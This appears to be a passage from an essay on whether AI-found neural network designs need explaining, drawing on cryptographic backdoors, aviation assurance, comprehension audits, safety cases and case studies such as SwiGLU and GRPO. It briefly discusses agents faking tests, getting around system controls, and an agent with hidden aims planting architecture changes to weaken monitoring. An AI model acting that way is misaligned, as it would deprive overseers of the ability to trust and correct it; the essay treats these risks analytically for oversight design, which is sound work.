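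In a search for designs, one model could propose a layer, write the test and report the result, so a mistaken idea of what makes a comparison fair would affect every stage. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and an automated Claude reviewer was reading the proposed changes. Anthropic also used Claude to judge whether its own coding sessions had succeeded. In another study, Claude judged whether a Claude model or a human researcher had suggested the better next step in 129 investigations that had gone off course. Bodkin and colleagues list faults that an inattentive researcher might miss in an agent's work, including incomplete implementations, faked tests and attempts to get around system controls.

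People review their own work too. Shazeer is the only author of the SwiGLU paper, so he proposed the layer, tested it and reported the results himself. Human researchers can also share a mistake, as those who credited ReLU's success to its constant slope probably did. Automated review does catch some errors. Anthropic estimates that its Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. But the company attributes that code to its engineers, so the estimate may not apply to mistakes in Claude's own work.

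Copies of one model probably make more similar mistakes than any two people do. That similarity is a better reason for a higher standard than speed or lost knowledge, but it mainly supports independent checking, since an explanation written by the same model would be subject to the same blind spots as the design. A company could have a person or a model from a different family review the design, and could keep the scoring code where the searching agent cannot edit it.

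### What cryptographers learned from unexplained constants

A designer may also want something that users don't. This is hard to rule out for AI systems because, as Pachocki admits, no lab has yet adequately solved alignment and monitoring. Cryptographers have dealt for decades with designs from people whose motives they had reason to question, and two of their best-known cases ended very differently.

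In 1975 the US government published a proposed national cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM had developed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. DES depends on eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Anyone could read the tables, but IBM and the NSA did not publish the reasons for the numbers in them, and outsiders suspected a deliberate weakness.

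The suspicion about the tables was wrong. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages with chosen differences and studying how those differences spread. DES resisted it unusually well, and versions with random tables were much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, revealed that the designers had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, they had kept this secret because explaining the tables would have exposed a method that worked against many other ciphers.

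Anyone who had replaced the unexplained tables with random ones would therefore have made DES less secure. The critics were right, however, that the 56-bit key was too short, a weakness anyone could see. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key by trial and error in less than three days. The designers' hidden knowledge also had limits, since they had apparently not strengthened the tables against linear cryptanalysis, an attack Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993.

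Dual_EC_DRBG was a much worse case. It is a method of generating the unpredictable numbers that encryption needs, and the US standards agency NIST approved it in 2006. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together. Each step turns a secret number *s* into a new secret number *s′* and then an output:

$$s' = x(sP), \qquad \text{output} = x(s'Q)\ \text{without its first 16 bits}$$

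Here *sP* means *P* added to itself *s* times, and *x* gives a point's horizontal coordinate. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that anyone who knew a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ* could use an output to predict everything that followed. That person could try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, recover the point *s′Q*, and multiply it by *d* to get *s′P*, whose horizontal coordinate is the next secret number.

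Nobody can feasibly calculate *d* from the two points, but whoever created the points could have chosen *d* at the same time. The standard did not explain where the points came from. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the method and later withdrew it. Nobody has published *d*, so the back door remains unproven, but a later case showed that the danger was real. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced the *Q* in its version of the generator.

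Cryptographers now prefer constants with a visible origin, which they call "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". SHA-256, a widely used method of computing digital fingerprints, takes its constants from the square and cube roots of the first prime numbers. But *How to Manipulate Curve Standards*, by Daniel Bernstein and colleagues, showed that a dishonest designer could still try many natural-looking ways of generating constants and publish the one that produced a weak result.

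The comparison holds best for AI-found designs with many unexplained details. SwiGLU's formula has no unusual constants where something could be hidden, but a long training program may have dozens, along with choices about data and its order. Its test scores could look excellent even if one of these details had an unwanted effect.

But a back door in an architecture would be harder to build. Whoever knew *d* could rely on exact mathematics, while an agent that wanted to make future models harder to monitor would have to predict how a new layer would change them after training, which is hard even for a curve as simple as Swish. Sabotage through a layer therefore seems unlikely for now, though more capable agents may get better at such predictions. The cryptographers' remedy is also hard to copy. Almost any constants will do for SHA-256, whereas a search keeps particular constants because they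 score well. Engineers could instead replace an odd-looking value with a nearby round number, and ask for a reason if the gain disappears.

### What would also apply to a hurried human team

The arguments from speed, secrecy and lost knowledge would also apply to a human team that tried hundreds of layers a week, kept its results secret, wrote code faster than anyone could read it, and put the winner into the company's next large model. Hill accepts that his own argument extends to humans too. He would not entrust decisions to people who changed as fast as AI and whose hidden thinking was as varied and as indifferent to human concerns as AI's may be. A rule based on these reasons should cover the way a company develops and adopts designs, because a rule limited to AI-found designs would exempt a human team that worked the same way.

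Shared blind spots and hidden aims are more closely tied to AI. Members of a human team usually have different backgrounds and some idea of one another's motives, and a company loses both advantages when it gives every job to copies of one model. But "AI-found" is too broad a category even for these concerns. The 2017 search behind Swish could not represent a future model, let alone try to influence one. The concern about hidden aims applies to agents that can understand they are designing AI systems. It also applies to people with aims of their own, as critics believed the NSA had.

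Explaining why a design works better would not settle that concern either. Engineers could correctly explain why the numbers from Dual_EC_DRBG looked random, whether or not somebody else could predict them. They needed an explanation of that side effect, the way the design could make its numbers predictable. A higher standard for agents that may have aims of their own should therefore require independent checks and an explanation of the side effects through which a design could do serious harm, even if nobody yet knows why it improves the score.

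## The case for requiring understanding only where safety depends on it

Nobody could explain every side effect of every new design, because changing one layer can alter a trained model in too many ways to list. Supporters of the graded view therefore want to focus explanation on the designs that could do the most damage. A company could adopt an unexplained layer that makes training slightly cheaper once good tests had confirmed the gain. But if a change might hide a model's misbehaviour, the company would have to understand that effect before adopting it.

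### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard of evidence

Philosophers call the underlying idea *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that this decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

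A simple calculation shows how this works for a design. Suppose that using it brings a gain *G* if it is harmless and a loss *L* if it is harmful. On average, using it is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that it is harmful satisfies

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

A company can accept up to a 10% chance of harm if the loss would be nine times the gain, but only up to 0.1% if the loss would be 999 times the gain. Who found the design affects the decision only through *p*, the chance of harm. A company that suspects an agent of having its own aims should raise its estimate of *p*, but it has no reason to do so for a curve like Swish.

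Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such judgments enter long before the final decision. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts who examined the same liver slides disagreed about how many showed tumours, but they still had to classify the borderline ones. Counting too many could lead to needless regulation, while counting too few could leave people exposed to a poison. Engineers who test a new layer make similar choices when they discard an odd training run or decide which behaviours to measure.

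Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that researchers sometimes need to make these choices jointly with the people affected, because the choices involve values. They would also let doctors use an AI-found treatment before anyone understands how it works, provided it has succeeded in clinical trials. Scientists would record it as verified but not yet understood and prioritize explaining it. A company could keep a similar list of its unexplained designs, so that engineers would at least know where to look when a model behaved strangely.

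### Assurance levels in aviation

Aircraft engineers already gather more evidence where a failure would do more harm. Under DO-178C, a standard that US and European regulators accept for aircraft software, they first work out the worst effect a fault in a program could have on the aircraft. This sets the program's level, which determines how many objectives they have to meet. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

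| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

At level C, the engineers' tests have to run every statement in the program. At level B, the tests must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If some code never runs in these tests, engineers have to find out why it is there, and remove it if it serves no purpose. They therefore have to be able to describe both what the code does and what it is for.

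Engineers need this kind of evidence because they cannot test for very rare failures directly. The usual limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a system meets this limit, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on a single test rig. This is probably the best argument for requiring understanding of some AI designs, because a company can measure a small loss of accuracy in an afternoon but cannot run enough tests to rule out a rare disaster.

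Part of the aviation method does not apply to neural networks. Engineers can assign a cabin entertainment system a low level because they can isolate it, so that a fault in it cannot reach the flight controls. The layers of a neural network cannot be isolated this way, because each layer's output feeds into the next. If engineers graded layers by the worst thing the whole model could do, every layer in a powerful model would be at level A, and the graded view would require understanding everything. Its supporters therefore have to grade a change by the specific ways it could cause harm, such as disabling a safeguard.

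### Who has to explain what in a comprehension audit

Aviation engineers demonstrate their understanding largely through documents and test records. AI agents can now write both, so Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to question people directly. Each of their *comprehension audits* covers one contribution, a piece of research that somebody is responsible for, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training recipe. Auditors may pick a contribution at random, because it is important or new, or because they suspect from the records that nobody read the code carefully.

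The auditors study the contribution without telling the team. Then, at short notice, they call the people who directed the work and accepted its results to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. These people answer for the whole contribution, however much of it AI agents produced. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. Nobody has to know everything, as long as at least one person can answer for each important aspect.

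Bodkin and colleagues set three tiers of understanding. The highest is thorough knowledge of design, code and process, and the second is good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. The lowest covers the root causes of a model's behaviour, for which the industry's general understanding is enough.

The lowest tier requires teams to explain AI-found designs only as well as people can explain human-found ones. As long as nobody can say why SwiGLU helps, a team does not have to say why an AI-found layer helps. If researchers learn to explain such things, the standard rises for everyone. The weakness is that a whole industry can be ignorant of something dangerous. If no company knew how a type of layer affected monitoring, every team could pass without knowing.

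Bodkin and colleagues wrote a fictional example, with Claude's help, of what an audit might catch. A team has built a program, about 70% of it written by agents, that runs many training experiments and passes the best-scoring model to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program ignores runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the program fills in those runs' missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A failed run could therefore outscore a completed one on tests it never reached, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed every code change.

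In a second example, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result, reports the second score, and cannot justify discarding the first. Because the engineer understands the weakness once it is pointed out, the auditors pass the team and advise it to be more careful. Comprehension audits are meant to detect missing knowledge and do not certify that the research is sound, so a company would still need other people to check the results.

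The possible grades are a pass, a conditional pass and a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important parts, or gaps left by a colleague who has moved on, and comes with a deadline. A single critical gap causes a failure. The company then has to pause work on the contribution and the release of everything that depends on it, including internal systems, until the team shows it has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the pause continues in the meantime.

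### How many audits are enough

Suppose that a share *f* of a company's contributions would fail. If auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance that they miss every failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find at least one with probability *p*, they need

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

With a failure rate of 25% and a target of 99%, the formula gives 16.01. Sixteen audits reach only 98.998%, so the auditors need 17. Bodkin and colleagues consider this a modest number for three months.

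| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures hold only if an audit always exposes a team that does not understand its work. If half of such teams convinced the auditors that they did, the effective failure rate would drop from 25% to 12.5%, and the auditors would need 35 audits.

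Random audits are also much better at revealing a general decline than at finding one dangerous change. If only one of a company's 400 contributions in three months were dangerous, 17 random audits would have about a 4% chance of including it. Auditors should therefore always examine the work that could do the most harm, and randomly sample the rest to see whether understanding is slipping. Bodkin and colleagues allow for this by letting auditors choose many contributions for their importance.

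### Whether the person who decides understands enough

The executive who approves a system may know much less about it than the people who built it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for such a person to show that they understand enough. Experts first prepare an *Understanding Basis*, which sets out the argument that the system is safe, along with the evidence and simplifications behind that argument. One possible simplification is that an AI hides its behaviour much as a person would. The experts have to argue that each simplification is accurate enough for the decision.

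The decision-maker then writes a *Personal Understanding Statement* covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. For each, they should be able to follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, challenge it, say how it would have to be revised, and predict what would happen if circumstances changed. They may rely on a colleague's understanding of a difficult part if they can justify trusting that colleague.

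A manager could apply the graded view by keeping a register of everything they do not fully understand, noting how well they understand each item and whether their decision depends on it. If the decision does not depend on it, the gap can stay. If it does, the manager has to close the gap, justify relying on someone else, or hold back the decision. In 2020 a manager could have recorded that nobody knew why multiplying two lists helped, and that the choice of SwiGLU did not depend on knowing, because Shazeer had measured the gain. But if a manager was relying on a monitor and did not know whether it would still work with a new layer, that gap would block approval.

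Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company whose robots work beside people. Its chief executive wanted to let a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 write the robots' software. The team started with Google DeepMind's safety argument that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). They found that the argument relied on Google's internal oversight, which a customer would not have. It also covered only severe harm, which they took to mean more than $1 billion, while the fictional company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. They changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence.

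The method therefore helped a small team find serious problems in a safety argument. It is less clear whether it would reveal that a confident executive did not understand such an argument, because nobody took the tests the team devised to check the decision-maker's understanding. The team also had no evidence on how well their proposed controls would work, and they had not derived the safety target of 1 in 10,000 used in their own argument.

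### What the law and companies already require

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to write down reasons for their designs. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", along with their training methods and what they designed the model to optimise. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission can fine providers from August 2026. Providers must show the documents to regulators on request but need not publish them. The Act sets a nearly identical requirement for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for those systems.

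The wording covers both human and AI-found designs, but it does not specify how good a rationale must be. A company could probably comply by writing that it chose SwiGLU because it scored better in fair comparisons. Bodkin and colleagues raise a similar problem with another of the Act's rules. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, but does not make clear how well. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when a company would first try a new design. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Act and a Californian law, covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

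Companies are also beginning to write *safety cases*, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They can explain this without knowing why each layer improves results. But if their argument depends on reading a model's chain of thought, they need to know whether a new design would make the chain of thought unreadable.

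OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that nobody should continue a large reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability, which makes the rigour of aviation hard to match. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says the guidelines cover how the company trains the model to behave well, confines it, and monitors it. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

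A colleague from outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If a serious incident occurs, researchers look for the cause with ablations or by having the model repeat parts of its work. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes further reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release.

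The guidelines come close to the graded view because they focus on the safeguards and do not require a theory of every layer. A safety case would cover a new layer only if somebody noticed that it affected one of those safeguards. Whoever writes the dissenting report might notice, but that person works for OpenAI, as do the leaders with a veto. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, outside groups including METR and Apollo Research are starting to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators includes testing what staff understand.

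### Expert time and rehearsed answers

Comprehension audits would take time from people who are hard to replace. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would need about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from a company's staff, not counting the time needed to get the auditors started. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. A large AI company could easily spare the staff time. Finding auditors would be harder, because they need the same expertise as the researchers they question and must not depend on the company's goodwill. The estimate also leaves out delays. If a failed audit held up a major release, the delay could cost far more than the audit.

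These drawbacks are a good reason to be selective, but they are small compared with those of requiring an explanation of every benefit, which would have kept SwiGLU out of use for years.

A team might also pass by learning its answers just before the meeting. Short notice makes this harder, as do follow-up questions like the one that exposed the fictional program. Auditors would compare the answers with records from the time of the work, and team members would have to admit when they had learned something afterwards. Cramming would at least leave the team understanding that piece of work. The greater danger is that teams would study only what they expected auditors to pick, which is another reason to choose some audits at random. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated systems more carefully.

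No company has tried these audits yet, so nobody knows how many unprepared teams would pass. In the proposed trial, two auditors would grade each team separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement. That would show whether the grading is consistent, but a fluent team could fool both auditors.

### Choosing what to examine

The most serious objection to the graded view is that nobody knows in advance which designs matter for safety. Aviation has had this problem too. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it quickly. The grading system worked as intended, but the estimate it relied on was wrong, and two crashes followed.

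Requiring explanations of every design would not solve this problem, because people would still have to decide which side effects to look for. A perfect account of why SwiGLU predicts text well would probably not have included the fact that an attacker would need a new method to copy it. It is more practical for a company to list the safeguards it relies on, such as a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, and check whether each would still work after every change. That list is much shorter than a list of everything a new layer might alter, though it will miss dangers the company has no safeguard against.

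If nobody can vouch for one of the safeguards, the design should get the stricter grade until somebody can. Engineers should be able to raise a grade, for instance when they move a layer they tested in a small model into one with far more freedom to act. Since a low grade saves the company time and money, someone outside the team should confirm it. How far to trust a low grade depends partly on how often seemingly harmless tricks have turned out to have effects nobody had looked for.

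## What became of unexplained tricks and of the explanations offered for them

Nobody seems to have counted how often harmless-looking tricks turn out to have unexpected effects, but researchers have studied some cases well, and each side in the debate can find support in them. Some tricks worked for years before anyone explained them. At least one famous trick had an explanation that most people believed until somebody tested it. Many tricks stopped helping when other researchers tried them, and a few had side effects that people noticed only when they used the tricks for something new.

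### SwiGLU, explained six years later

Shazeer credited SwiGLU's success to divine benevolence. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, offers a mathematical reason. Suppose that a network with a single hidden layer has to copy a curve, given one input *x*. A ReLU layer can only draw a chain of straight lines, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on. In a gated layer, each active neuron multiplies two straight-line expressions:

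$$(Gx+g)(Ux+u) = GU\,x^2 + (Gu+gU)\,x + gu$$

Here *G*, *g*, *U* and *u* are learned numbers. Because the result contains *x*², the layer can draw a chain of parabolas, which follow a smooth curve more closely than straight lines do. Queiruga used ReLU as the gate to keep the mathematics simple, but Swish behaves almost the same way for large inputs. Two SwiGLU units can even produce *x*² exactly, as *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) proves:

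$$x\,\mathrm{Swish}(x) + (-x)\,\mathrm{Swish}(-x) = x^2\big(\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)\big) = x^2$$

To see how much this helps, divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* equal pieces of width *h* = 1/*n*, with one neuron for each. A straight line that meets the curve at both ends of a piece misses the bend in between, which leaves an error proportional to *h*². A parabola can match the bend as well, so its error is proportional to *h*³. The number of parameters *P* grows in step with *n*, so the loss *L* (here the typical size of the error) falls as

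$$L_{\mathrm{ReLU}} \propto P^{-2}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{gated}} \propto P^{-3}$$

Doubling the parameters cuts the error to a quarter in the ordinary layer and to an eighth in the gated one. Queiruga checked this by training networks of up to 50 neurons to copy a smooth curve, and measured exponents of −2.18 and −3.12. The theory also led to a new layer that multiplies three expressions and might reach −4. It reached about −3.5, so its error fell faster than the gated layer's, as the theory predicted, but not by as much.

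It is much less clear that this is why SwiGLU helps language models. Queiruga warns that the effect may not dominate in large models, since the derivation covers shallow networks and smooth curves with one input. On a real airfoil data set, the gated layer still improved faster than the ordinary one (with exponents of −0.39 and −0.25), but on California house prices both had an exponent of −0.09.

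Another difficulty is that Shazeer's bilinear layer, which has no activation function, gave most of SwiGLU's improvement but would be nearly useless in Queiruga's one-input problem. Without a gate to switch neurons on and off, the sum of any number of parabolas is just one parabola, so extra neurons would add nothing. The chain of parabolas therefore can't account for most of the gain in Shazeer's model. Multiplication may still help in a looser sense, by giving a network useful terms that an ordinary layer has to approximate.

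If the faster rate carried over to language models, gated models should pull further ahead as they grow. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly ten architectures improve with more computing power, and their results show no sign of a growing advantage. The plain Transformer scored 0.54 and a version with GELU gates scored 0.49, where a higher score means faster improvement. The gated version predicted text better at the four smaller sizes, but the two were level at the largest, about 2.9 billion parameters. The smaller gated models also had somewhat more parameters than the plain ones they were compared with, which probably exaggerated their early lead.

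Engineers can explain well why SwiGLU helps on simple problems, but only partly why it helps the language models that use it. A strict rule requiring a design's benefits to be explained might still exclude it.

### Batch normalization, explained wrongly

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a trick that soon became standard in image recognition. Networks usually train on small batches of examples. For each number *x* inside a layer, batch normalization takes the mean *m* and variance *v* over the current batch, rescales *x*, and then lets the network adjust the result with two learned numbers, γ and β:

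$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. With this change, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy also offered an explanation for why batch normalization worked. As the early layers of a network learn, the mean and variance of their outputs change, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. They called this change *internal covariate shift* and argued that holding the mean and variance steady would reduce it. By 2018 this was the most widely accepted explanation.

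Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the account by reintroducing the shift. They trained an image network with batch normalization and added random noise after each normalization layer, changing the noise's mean and spread at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalization. If stability explained the benefit of batch normalization, the benefit should have disappeared. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the network without normalization, which could not train at all when they added the same amount of noise to it.

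"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" also tested a broader definition of internal covariate shift, measuring how much an update to the earlier layers changed the direction in which training would adjust a later layer. Networks with batch normalization often showed more of this shift than networks without it.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization helps by smoothing the relationship between a network's parameters and its loss. The best direction for the next adjustment then stays reliable over a longer distance, so training can take bigger steps. They supported this with measurements and proofs that hold under certain conditions. But according to *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), batch normalization did not improve this smoothness in a network trained on its whole data set at every step, so the replacement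 explanation is incomplete at best.

Batch normalization would have passed a legibility requirement in 2015 with a false explanation. That would have done little harm in itself, because the benefit was real, but the explanation could have misled people about what to try next. Santurkar and colleagues found other ways of normalizing that made the inputs less steady than no normalization did, yet trained about as well as the original. Anyone who believed the 2015 explanation would have had reason to reject them. A company that requires explanations should probably also require an experiment that could prove them wrong. The noise experiment used a standard network and small pictures, so it would have been practical from the start.

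### Modifications that did not transfer

Most tricks never become famous enough for anyone to investigate why they work. In 2021 Narang and colleagues at Google tested many of them in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, building 51 variants of the Transformer in the same code and training them with the same settings. Only 15 predicted unseen text better than the plain version, and only six also did better on all four language tasks.

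Those six were SwiGLU, two close relatives of it, a simpler form of normalization, and two designs that hold several times as many parameters but use only some of them at a time. Shazeer helped to invent five of the six. He also co-wrote the comparison, which used a software library he had helped to write. He may have been unusually good at this, but Narang and colleagues suspected that gains depend on details of the code, since many of the variants that helped came from the same code.

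They considered other reasons for the failures. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Two improved on its first result, but none matched the plain Transformer. The low success rate is a little unfair to some variants, though, because their inventors wanted models that were smaller or needed less computation. One variant reused the same parameters in every layer and had 65 million instead of 223 million, so a worse score was to be expected.

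Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, using 19 newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much scores vary by chance, and compared the models by their average scores on 12 tests.

| Comparison | What counts as helping | Helped | Share |
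|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | Better prediction of unseen text | 15 of 51 | 29% |
| Narang and colleagues | Also better on all four language tasks | 6 of 51 | 12% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Test scores better than luck would usually produce | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Still better after allowing for 19 attempts | 2 of 19 | 11% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Also trained successfully at 3 billion parameters | 1 of 19 | 5% |

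The last row makes the results look slightly worse than they are. Seven promising modifications completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. But Zhao and colleagues trained the unmodified model only once at that size, so an unusually low score on that run would have made all seven modifications look better than they were.

The modification that dropped out at the end, HybridNorm, moves some of the normalization to a later point in each layer. It passed at 1.2 billion parameters, then broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion. Researchers had described this kind of instability in 2020 and knew that it gets worse as networks get deeper. An engineer who understood why it happens would have had good reason to distrust the result from the smaller model.

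Rankings can also reverse as models grow. Tay and colleagues trained more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. One architecture was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had found. These are its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

| Size | Plain Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
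| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

Anyone who compared only the two smallest sizes would have chosen the wrong architecture for a large model. At the large size, the Evolved Transformer scored lower than the other architecture despite having more parameters, about 1 billion compared with 738 million.

### A leak between training examples

Ioffe and Szegedy pointed out in 2015 that batch normalization makes a network's output for one example depend on the other examples in the batch. This mattered little when people used batch normalization to classify labelled photographs, but a great deal in *contrastive learning*, which trains networks without labels. The network is given two altered versions of the same picture and has to pick out the matching pair from many other pictures. Doing this well should require learning what the pictures show.

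He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, found that batch normalization let a network get around its training task, which was to match two versions of the same picture. They had split each batch among several processors, and each processor normalized its own share. Both versions of a picture went to the same processor, so the mean and variance of that share could reveal where the match was. Accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9%, but the network soon became less useful for recognising objects. The researchers fixed the problem by shuffling the pictures so that the two versions were normalized alongside different pictures.

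Other groups ran into the same leak. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) reports that batch normalization harmed large networks that learned by predicting one patch of an image from others. *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (2020) reports that batch normalization carried information between past speech and future speech, which the network was supposed to predict from the past. Both teams switched to a kind of normalization that does not leak information this way. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) describes other remedies, such as pooling the statistics across all processors.

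The training score did not help find this fault, because it looked best when the fault was worst. He and colleagues could see the problem because they also measured something else. Knowing why batch normalization speeds up training would not have helped either. The original description contained the useful clue, but someone had to reread it and notice that, in the new task, the other examples in the batch could reveal the answer.

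### Why wrong answers grew longer

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. The model writes a group of answers to each question. A program gives each answer a reward *R*, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the words of better-than-average answers more likely and the words of worse ones less likely. Leaving out some technical limits, the push on each token (a word or part of a word) in answer *i* is

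$$\text{push per token} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)} \cdot \frac{1}{\text{length}_i}$$

where std(*R*) is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that both divisions distort training.

If half the answers in a group are right, each wrong answer receives a total push of −1, spread evenly over its tokens. Each token gets −0.005 in a 200-token answer but only −0.0005 in a 2,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and the model's wrong answers gradually get longer. Dividing by length also favours short right answers over long ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. A question with one right answer in eight counts about 1.5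 times as much as a question with four.

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was developing advanced reasoning, such as checking its own work. Liu and colleagues argued that some of the growth came from the formula. They removed both divisions and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With the original formula, answers kept getting longer even after the rewards had almost stopped improving. The corrected formula prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, without reducing accuracy. Answers still grew somewhat as rewards rose, so the formula probably did not cause all of the growth.

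The same fault turned up in software for an older method, PPO. The PPO formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source versions and found that all five divide by it. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from an earlier stage of training, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

Accounts differ on how much the length bias matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds the same bias in a separate analysis and traces much of it to wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect within a single GRPO step as not very significant, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly cancel, but finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method. By November 2026, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, covered both flaws and their repairs.

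Liu and colleagues read the GRPO formula closely, asked what behaviour it would reward, and ran an experiment to check. They didn't need a theory of why reinforcement learning improves reasoning, and anyone could have done the same when GRPO first appeared in 2024.

### Survivors and missing failures

These cases support the parity view in that people benefited from SwiGLU and batch normalization for years without a sound account of why they helped, and the account that came with batch normalization was wrong. The two side effects are better evidence for the graded view, because people could have found both faults by asking what a correct description of the trick implied for the task. The cases give almost no support for holding only AI-found designs to a higher standard, because people invented nearly all of these tricks.

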